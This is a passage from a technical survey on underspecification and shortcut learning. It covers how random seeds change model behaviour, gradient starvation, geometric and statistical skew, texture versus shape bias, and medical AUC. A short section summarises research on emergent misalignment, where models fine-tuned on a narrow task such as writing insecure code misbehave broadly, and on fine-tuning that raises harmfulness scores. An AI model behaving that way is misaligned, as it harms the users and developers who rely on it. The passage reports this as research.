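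For 1,000 smaller ResNets trained on ImageNet, the corrected spread in accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet itself and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same kinds of objects. The runs were therefore almost exactly equal on the training distribution but really did differ on the drawings. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' account, but the differences were small. Jordan estimates that 50 runs would typically include a pair whose accuracies on the drawings differ by a little over one point.

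The ObjectNet results are similar. D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy varied more between runs than it would if errors fell at random among them (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50). Yet the standard deviation was only 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the pretrained network, while the two networks' average accuracies were 26 points apart. For photographs like these, choosing a better network would therefore improve accuracy far more than choosing a better seed. Held-out accuracy also predicted part of the variation between runs of the pretrained network, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

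Even on pixelated pictures, the 50 ResNets lost an average of 56 points of accuracy, and this loss was much larger than the differences between seeds. Most of the loss in these vision tests was common to every run.

### Retinas and skin

D'Amour and colleagues next tested a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times with different initial weights and tested each model on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC varied more between models on the new camera than on the standard test set.

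The new-camera set had only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard set, so its scores were noisier. D'Amour and colleagues allowed for the difference in size and still found that chance would not easily explain the larger variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models also differed in calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 100 patients a 30% risk each, about 30 of them should have the condition. The two models' calibration was almost identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. A clinic that set its referral threshold using one model could not safely keep that threshold after retraining.

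The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Across ten fine-tuning runs, accuracy varied more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to estimate how much variation chance would produce in groups this small. In three of the four groups they tested, the variation was consistent with chance. It was unusually high in the fourth, which had 798 pictures (p = 0.03), but four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one result that extreme. They describe the analysis as exploratory. It gives a reason to check skin types separately but does not establish that the seed affects accuracy on them.

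### Gender cues in a language model

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a version with 340 million parameters five times, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times for each task. This gave them 100 models per task and let them separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure reliance on gender, the researchers paired sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with a sentence about a woman and with one about a man, then compared the model's two ratings. For each model, they calculated how strongly the gap between these ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored gender would show no correlation. The 100 models had similar scores on the task itself, where their ratings had correlations of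 0.87 to 0.90 with people's ratings, but their correlations with the employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

In the other task, the model decides which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among very different types of systems, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of system. Models from the same pretraining run tended to cluster, which means fine-tuning did not erase differences from pretraining.

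More accurate models did not rely noticeably more on gender. The rank correlations between task performance and gender reliance were 0.21 and 0.08, and both confidence intervals included zero. If the tasks had required gender cues, as in a structural conflict, models that relied on them less should have been less accurate. On this evidence, a developer could choose a model that relies less on gender and lose little or no accuracy.

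The five pretrained copies also differed before any fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test of whether language models prefer stereotyped sentences to sensible alternatives, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. That was wider than the gap between the top six models on the public ranking at the time, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. A ranking based on one copy of each model could easily have been different.

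### The HANS test

The widest differences between seeds come from natural language inference. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for this task. They varied only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

They then used HANS, a test with examples designed to make three rules fail. These rules work well on MNLI but ignore grammar. Under each rule, a superficial feature of the sentences is enough to count the second as a consequence of the first.

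| Rule | First sentence | Second sentence, wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All its words occur in the first sentence | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| It is an unbroken stretch of the first sentence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| It is a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

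HANS also contains pairs for which each rule gives the right answer. A model that follows a rule will do very well on those pairs and very badly on the traps. The only two possible answers are "follows" and "does not follow", so guessing scores 50%.

On held-out MNLI data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. On examples designed so that the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, they scored from 5% to 55%. The simplest of these examples swap subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". One model scored 0% on these and another scored 66%. Test-set noise can't explain differences that large. Two teams that each trained one of these models could have published opposite conclusions about whether BERT can tell subjects from objects.

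But much of the failure was common to all the models. They averaged 28% on the word-overlap traps, well below the score expected from guessing. On traps for the other two rules, they averaged 5% and 13%, and the highest scores were 14% and 24%. The seed affected how much a model relied on the word-overlap rule, but nearly all the models relied heavily on the other two.

If every run fails in the same way, the cause might be structural conflict, meaning that the superficial rule is more accurate on MNLI. It might also be simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour simple rules even when better ones would score as well. Repeated training cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it will miss good models that the pipeline rarely returns. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat differences between seeds as a conservative sign of underspecification. They expect that changing other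 arbitrary choices, such as the optimiser or the batch size, would reveal a much larger set of near-optimal models.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that training is about equally likely to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models that is consistent with this. In that work, Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap traps and those that failed lie in separate basins, or regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A few more training steps would therefore be unlikely to turn one kind of model into the other.

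McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining as well would make the results vary even more. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with their five pretrained copies of the larger BERT. Accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs from the same genres as the training data stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while performance on HANS varied both between and within the five groups. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS performance was 0.07. Accuracy on pairs with spelling errors was somewhat easier to predict, with correlations of about 0.4. Success on one stress test was usually a poor guide to success on another, so a developer could not find the most reliable model by running just one test.

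### Hospital routines and kidney injury

D'Amour and colleagues' last experiment examines a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in the morning as part of a routine set of tests, and take extra samples at other times from patients who need closer monitoring. The time and type of a test therefore partly reflect how worried the staff are, and this pattern may differ at another hospital.

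D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. On the standard test set, the models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a 100-point measure that rewards finding true cases with few false alarms. When the researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. In two models that differed only in seed, these changes to the data reversed different numbers of decisions, and mostly for different patients and times.

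Time of day and the choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine, but kidney function also varies over the day and the removed blood tests contained medical information, so even a sound model would be expected to lose some accuracy. The difference between seeds is harder to explain this way, because both models had the same information. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day reached the same held-out performance. Developers could therefore remove the reliance on the clock without lowering performance on the standard test, as underspecification implies.

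### Newer language models

Repeating these experiments in full on one of today's largest models would require training it dozens of times, which would be enormously expensive, so researchers have used cheaper substitutes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They trained 80 such copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored close to 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above that level.

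This shows that the seed can still determine whether a language model acquires a skill, but it is not a clear example of underspecification. The training data included MMLU questions, so an ordinary held-out test would easily have identified the failed copies. Zhao and colleagues give a closer example, in which small networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many network sizes, hundreds of seeds again split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. In single-layer networks, every run failed at 40 digits despite perfect accuracy on the lengths in training.

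In one example from grammar, two rules get equal scores by construction. To turn "The bird has flown" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and both rules give "Has the bird flown?" For "The bird that can sing has flown", only the second rule works, since the first produces "Can the bird that sing has flown?" *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained language models only on sentences for which the rules agree. Both rules score 100% on held-out data, but on sentences where they disagree, the main-clause rule scores 100% and the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%. When the training data did not clearly favour either rule, the outcome varied between random seeds.

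Larger models show some sensitivity too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed moved the scores more than any change to the data or training recipe that the study tried, yet all three models always reasoned in Greek. The same training can therefore produce one behaviour consistently while another varies with the seed. Because the benchmark scores differed, ordinary testing would again catch this sensitivity. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' word predictions grow more alike across seeds late in training, which is relevant to whether scale reduces seed sensitivity.

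Such differences are more worrying when they affect safety, because a test of the main task would not measure it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same harmless instructions with five different random seeds. After four passes through the data, the five models' harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This would be underspecification if the models also followed ordinary instructions equally well. The seed mattered less than the fine-tuning itself, which made every model more harmful than the original.

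Emergent misalignment is another case in which models with similar scores can behave very differently. The term refers to models that behave badly across many subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, and only two showed the effect consistently across seeds. The effect appeared late in training, after performance on the narrow task had nearly stopped improving, so developers who stopped earlier could get almost the same task performance without the wider misbehaviour.

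By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong examples of models that behaved better outside the task with a similar or lower training loss. The search covered only this task and one kind of change, so it may have missed better models. But if a very low loss on the narrow task usually comes with bad behaviour elsewhere, retraining with new seeds will not remove that behaviour, and developers would have to change the data or accept a slightly worse fit.

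## Why training settles on one feature rather than another

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models from different seeds, yet nearly all followed the same superficial rules on HANS. Structural conflict is one possible explanation, but networks also settle on superficial cues when the intended feature would score just as well. In those cases the explanation must lie in the training procedure, the design of the network or the arrangement of the examples.

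### How an early lead becomes permanent

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps that lower the loss. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. In this example, both features always have the same sign as the label, so either alone would give perfect accuracy. The intended feature is +1 or −1, and the cue is +3 or −3.

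At the start both weights are zero, so every example has the same loss. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the feature times the label, which is 1 for the intended feature and 3 for the cue. The cue's weight therefore grows three times as fast. The classifier multiplies that weight by a value three times as large, so the cue's contribution to the total grows nine times as fast.

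With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−m), where *m* is the total times the label, the size of each later step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when *m* reaches 5, and by then training has almost stopped. The cue contributes 4.5 of the 5 and the intended feature 0.5. Held-out accuracy is 100%, but if the cue reverses in deployment, *m* becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4 and the classifier gets every input wrong.

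Without the cue, the intended feature's contribution would have grown to 5. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) gave a formal account of it in *Gradient Starvation*. A feature that training picks up early lowers the loss on the examples it explains, which leaves little loss to drive learning of the other features. As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs so that one feature cannot dominate the total so easily.

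### Simple features and available features

In this example, training settled on the cue because its values were larger. It can also settle on a cue because the cue has a simpler relation to the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one picture. They always paired a zero with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could tell the two classes apart by either half. The networks used only the digit. Randomising the digits in the test pictures cut accuracy to about the level of guessing, while randomising the vehicles hardly changed it. This is an example of simplicity bias, which could also explain the shared failures on HANS.

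The cue a network learns can be as small as one pixel. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed a single pixel in every CIFAR-10 training picture, using one position and one colour for each of the ten classes. For each class, the researchers chose the position and colour that would differ most, and most consistently, from the original pictures. A ResNet-18, a small image classifier, reached 94.01% accuracy on ordinary test pictures after training on the original data, but only 15.56% after training on the altered data.

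A network trained on the original pictures still classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly, so the altered pixel had not damaged the pictures. When Wu and colleagues moved the pixels onto pictures from other classes, the network trained on altered pictures gave the pixel's class 72.43% of the time. A network that already classified CIFAR-10 well ended up with the same poor result after fine-tuning on the altered pictures. When the network trained on altered pictures first classified 90% of its training pictures correctly, its weights had also moved less from their starting values than those of a network trained on the originals had at the same point. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that gradient descent stops at the nearest adequate solution and never reaches the better one further away.

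A single pixel is hardly prominent to a person, so "simple" needs to be defined relative to the network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input and use it. In the linear example, both features were equally predictive, but the cue was more available because its values were larger.

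Hermann and colleagues generated datasets in which they could separately adjust how predictive and how available each feature was, and measured how far a model relied on a more available feature at the expense of a more predictive one. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function produced a bias. Making the cue more available also increased the bias on more natural images. A network may therefore rely on a cue that is less accurate than the intended feature on the training data. This is not structural conflict, and it means developers can't rule out a shortcut by showing that the intended feature predicts the label better.

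### Why rare counterexamples may not be enough

A cue that is right only 90% of the time leaves counterexamples in the training data, but these do not always force a model to use the intended feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show why this is so even for a linear classifier. They studied tasks that should be easy, because the intended feature determines the label perfectly, a straight boundary is enough to use it, and the cue is wrong for some examples.

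Their illustration is a dataset of cows and camels, in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. Let the label *y* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Let *x* be a feature that measures the animal's shape, and let the cue *c* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes

f = wx + sc

and answers with the sign of *f*. It is right when *yf* is positive.

When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent with the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weight norm, √(w² + s²), for which *yf* is at least 1 on every training example.

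First suppose that every animal is equally easy to recognise by shape, so *yx* = 1 throughout. The classifier must satisfy w + s ≥ 1 for the majority, which have the usual background, and w − s ≥ 1 for the minority, which have the other background. Adding the two conditions gives w ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet both are w = 1 and s = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the background, even if only one animal in a thousand has the other background.

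Real data has harder cases, such as a cow seen from behind, and a large group of examples will usually contain harder ones than a small group. Suppose that the hardest animal in the majority has *yx* = 0.2, while the hardest in the minority still has *yx* = 1. The conditions are now

0.2w + s ≥ 1 for the majority, and

w − s ≥ 1 for the minority.

A classifier that ignores the background has s = 0 and needs w = 5 to satisfy the first condition. Using the background allows smaller weights. The smallest meet both conditions exactly, with w = 5/3, s = 2/3 and a norm of about 1.8 instead of 5.

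This classifier gets every training example right, including all the cows on sand. But if the hardest cow moves from grass to sand, the classifier's output changes from 1 to 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and it labels the cow a camel. It also misclassifies any other animal on the wrong background with *yx* below 0.4. The classifier with w = 5 would get all of these right.

The argument also works when shape consists of many numbers and *w* is a list of weights. Write ‖w_all‖ for the smallest norm that classifies all the training data with a margin of at least 1 using shape alone, and ‖w_min‖ for the smallest that does so for the minority. Now give the background a weight of 1 and double the weights in w_min. Each minority example gets at least 2 from its shape and loses 1 to its background, which leaves a margin of at least 1. Each majority example gets 1 from its background, so it also has enough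 margin provided that w_min does not put it on the wrong side. The norm of this classifier is

√(1 + 4‖w_min‖²).

Whenever that value is smaller than ‖w_all‖, the classifier that ignores the background cannot have the smallest weights. In the cow example, that value is 2.24 and ‖w_all‖ is 5.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between ‖w_min‖ and ‖w_all‖ a geometric skew. For tasks of this kind, they prove that the weight on the cue lies within

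1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ s ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

As the cue becomes more reliable in training, the minority and the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ both shrink, which pushes the lower bound towards 1. Reversing the cue then changes the output by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. If the cue and the label are unrelated, the two norms become similar and the upper bound approaches 0.

The proof assumes that norms grow with the amount of data. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They suspect it happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder cases, but did not prove it.

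Nagarajan and colleagues also tested neural networks, to which the theorem does not strictly apply. They added a line to CIFAR-10 pictures and linked its colour to the class during training. A ResNet's accuracy fell by 10% or more on test pictures without that link. In another test, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one, regardless of species. Accuracy still fell by 20% or more when every test picture was greenish. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which someone checking the dataset only for visible cues would have missed.

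### Why more copies of the same example matter

A second effect, statistical skew, depends only on how many examples there are of each kind, whereas geometric skew depends on where they lie. In the earlier case where every animal has *yx* = 1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But gradient descent reaches that classifier only after unlimited training, and developers stop sooner.

Let *p* be the share of animals on the usual background. For the exponential loss e^(−yf), which behaves much like the logistic loss, the training can be worked out exactly. If both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, then after a training time *t*

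w + s = ln(1 + 2pt), and

w − s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

With *p* = 0.9, the background's weight *s* rises towards ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, and stays there. The classifier approaches the max-margin solution only because the weight on shape keeps growing, and this growth slows because the loss on every example is shrinking. The background's weight is 46% of the weight on shape at *t* = 10, 10% at *t* ≈ 100,000 and 5% at *t* ≈ 6 billion.

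Reversing the background cue without strengthening it would not change this classifier's answer, since w − s is always positive. But at *t* = 10, a reversed cue a little more than twice as strong as any in the training data would change it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove for a wider class of tasks that the cue's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

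One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks using two datasets. The first contained two copies of each picture, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. The second repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to the input space, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the second dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, with both digits and CIFAR-10 pictures.

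Giving minority examples more weight in the loss would undo a statistical skew, because it has the same effect as duplicating them. But it would not change the max-margin classifier, so with very long training the geometric skew would remain. Adding new, harder minority examples would reduce the geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the failure disappears when both skews are absent. They expect it to have many other causes in deep networks on harder tasks.

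### Shortcuts as the fastest directions of learning

A more general way to describe what a network learns first is the neural tangent kernel. For a network with output *f* and parameters θ, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for input *x* would change with each parameter. The kernel measures how far a small training step on *x′* also changes the output for *x*. It is large when the network treats the two inputs as similar. In extremely wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, which makes it possible to calculate the whole course of learning in advance.

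An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the inputs that the kernel only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. The error in a network's output is a sum of such patterns, and training with a squared-error loss shrinks each one separately. After time *t*, the fraction of a pattern's initial error that remains is e^(−ηλt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and η is the learning rate. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63% of the second pattern's error remains when the first's has fallen to 1%.

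Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analysed a linear network on data that forms clusters, such as water birds over water and water birds over land. If the clusters' centres lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for cluster *k* is

λₖ = σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²,

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μₖ‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Bigger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns to recognise their members sooner.

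A pattern's head start can last after training has finished. Lim and colleagues find that the final weight on each pattern, apart from its sign, is πₖ‖μₖ‖/λₖ. Suppose there are two clusters, each with ‖μₖ‖ = 1, and one has 90% of the data and the other 10%. If σ², the variance within each cluster, is 0.5, the final weights are 0.64 and 0.17. If σ² is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. The larger cluster therefore keeps its advantage when examples within each cluster vary widely, as real pictures do, but loses almost all of it when they are nearly identical.

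This adds a cause to those Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the max-margin classifier and training's slow approach to it. Lim and colleagues show that the preference for the big cluster can persist even when training penalises large margins, as it does with spectral decoupling.

Lim and colleagues checked the idea on nonlinear networks with datasets such as Waterbirds, in which pictures of birds are pasted onto backgrounds that match the type of bird 95% of the time. In a small convolutional network, the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background. They define availability as alignment with these top eigenfunctions, which makes Hermann and colleagues' idea measurable. Across several datasets, including tests with a ResNet-18, shortcut labels had lower predictability but higher availability than the true labels. The mathematics covers only linear networks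 and shortcuts that arise because some clusters are much bigger than others.

### Where in the network the shortcut lies

If a shortcut occupied one part of a network, developers could retrain that part and keep the rest. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way. They divided each of four types of image network into six blocks of layers, then trained two networks side by side that shared some blocks but not others. One network learned from clean data and the other from data with an added cue, such as a faint digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. The researchers varied which blocks learned from the altered data to measure how much each block contributed to the extra errors on clean pictures.

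No single block accounted for the whole effect. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and later layers mostly by losing information about the intended feature. The separate contributions usually did not add up to 100%, so the damage also depended on how the blocks interacted.

Retraining the last layer on balanced data could be enough to repair a network that still encodes the intended feature but gives it too little weight. If the later layers have discarded the feature, the last layer has less information to use. The layers that mattered most also varied with the dataset and the type of network, and Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that repairs aimed at particular layers should be designed for each combination.

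### A cat with elephant skin

The best-studied case of competition between features is texture against shape in image classifiers. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes how Robert Geirhos came to study it while trying to explain why a little noise confuses these networks so badly. Noise leaves an object's outline mostly intact but quickly destroys its fine local structure, so a network that depended on texture would fail on noisy images that a person could still recognise.

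In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested whether image classifiers rely more on shape or texture. They made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

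Their measure of shape bias counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for the ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on those pictures had a shape bias of about 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely mainly on texture or mainly on shape, depending on which features predict the label in the training data.

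In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The texture bias of ordinary ImageNet models came largely from data augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training images to add variety.

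The usual augmentation crops a random piece of each picture and enlarges it. A piece of a cat's flank still shows fur but no outline, so aggressive cropping makes texture a more reliable guide to the label than shape. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith cropped less aggressively and added colour changes, noise and blur, their models classified most images with conflicting shape and texture by shape. These models also did better than the baseline models on out-of-distribution test sets. The choice of network and training objective had a much smaller effect. The researchers could also recover shape information from the inner layers of models that classified mostly by texture, so those models had encoded shape but mostly didn't use it to choose the label.

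Kayyam (2026) disagrees that data is mainly responsible, arguing in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape* that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes in one direction only, are texture-biased by design and that more data or augmentation will not change this. The results with repainted pictures and gentler cropping count strongly against that claim if "texture-biased" means a low score on cue-conflict images. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, also report a shift towards shape after changing a model's training images to imitate the development of human vision. Kayyam's claim is more plausible if "shape" means the arrangement of a whole object, which the cue-conflict score does not measure directly.

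### What a conflict test leaves out

The shape-bias formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that five leading networks chose the correct shape in 35% of trials and the correct texture in 27% on images with conflicting cues that showed only the outline of each object. The formula gives them a shape bias of 35/62, or 56%, which is a slight preference for shape, but it leaves out the 38% of trials in which they matched neither cue. People identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. They had instructions to report one or the other, so the tests differed, but this cannot explain the gap, because people named the shape more often than the networks named shape and texture combined.

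*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes a related criticism. A test that sets shape against texture measures each only relative to the other, but a good model might use both. The paper instead proposes testing models on pairs of images made from the same local pieces, arranged to form a different object in each. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects. It cannot earn that credit by responding less to texture, although that would be enough to raise its shape bias.

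Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that forcing a choice between conflicting cues distorts the result. They instead suppress shape, texture or colour one at a time, for both people and networks, and treat a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of greater dependence on the suppressed feature. By this measure, the standard convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape (small arrangements of edges) rather than texture. More recent network designs and training methods reduced that dependence substantially.

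The conflict test and the suppression test can disagree about the same model without either being wrong. The conflict test measures which feature wins when two features point to different labels, while the suppression test measures whether the model can still classify the image correctly without one of them. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each label. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur contributes 3 points to "cat" and the outline 2, and no other label gets more than 1. If someone replaces the fur with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2, and the conflict test counts the network as relying on texture. If someone smooths away the fur instead, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1, and the suppression test finds no loss of accuracy.

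The test that more closely resembles the expected shift is better for predicting failures in deployment. Fog and blur remove fine texture without adding misleading texture, so a suppression test is more relevant to a road camera. A conflict test is more relevant when the cue may be associated with the wrong answer, as when a cow is photographed on sand.

### Whole shapes and local pieces

Some of the disagreement is about what "shape" means. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes earlier experiments in which networks labelled a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its texture, and also did poorly on silhouettes and outlines, where no texture competed. The researchers then took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and either rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges, or changed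 the edges and kept the overall shape. The networks did far better when the parts were rearranged than when the edges were changed, and people showed the opposite pattern. The researchers concluded that the networks used local contours and seemed to have no access to the shape of the whole object. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) also rearranged animal silhouettes while preserving their local features, and found that the networks were not sensitive to the whole configuration in the way people are.

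In a much larger comparison, published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested people and more than 200 networks of widely varying design and training. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but removed the usual overall shape.

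The networks did consistently worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. According to ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026), no model fully reproduced the human pattern of recognition. Models trained on pictures together with text came closer to human accuracy overall, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged by itself.

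In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the object easily, but most of the networks failed completely, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. This is another conflict test, and a model that has to choose one label for a picture full of crosses could reasonably choose "crossword puzzle". The plain silhouettes are stronger evidence about whole shapes because they contain no rival pattern. But they are still unfamiliar pictures, so a poor result could partly reflect the missing texture and colour, not just an inability to use the outline.

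These findings are compatible with Burgert and colleagues' result, because a network can depend heavily on local arrangements of edges, lose little when the texture is smoothed away, and still fail to recognise a cat from its silhouette. Whether to call such a network "biased towards texture" depends partly on whether a small arrangement of edges counts as texture or as shape. Both sets of experiments suggest that it will perform poorly when only an object's overall form remains.

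The features a model relies on also vary with the field. Burgert and colleagues ran the same suppression tests on models from other fields and found that models for medical images relied most on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than models for everyday photographs did. A developer therefore cannot assume that a preference measured on ImageNet will hold for a model trained on medical scans or satellite data.

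## Medical imaging: shortcuts found at new hospitals and in subgroups

Medical scans differ between hospitals in ways unrelated to disease, such as the make of the scanner or the markers that staff place beside the patient. A model can learn these differences alongside or instead of the signs of illness. Researchers can check for this through external validation, which means testing the model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. An internal test uses held-out patients from the same hospitals as the training data, so it is an in-distribution test.

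### What the AUC measures

Medical studies usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A diagnostic model estimates each patient's risk, and doctors act on risks above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. The curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that a random sick patient gets a higher risk estimate than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

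Accuracy is less useful for rare diseases. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

Some models, or crude rules, give only two risks, high and low. If a share *a* of sick patients and a share *b* of healthy patients get the high one, then

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2.

A rule that uses no medical knowledge can therefore get a high AUC if it picks out a group that contains most of the sick patients and few of the healthy ones.

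### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

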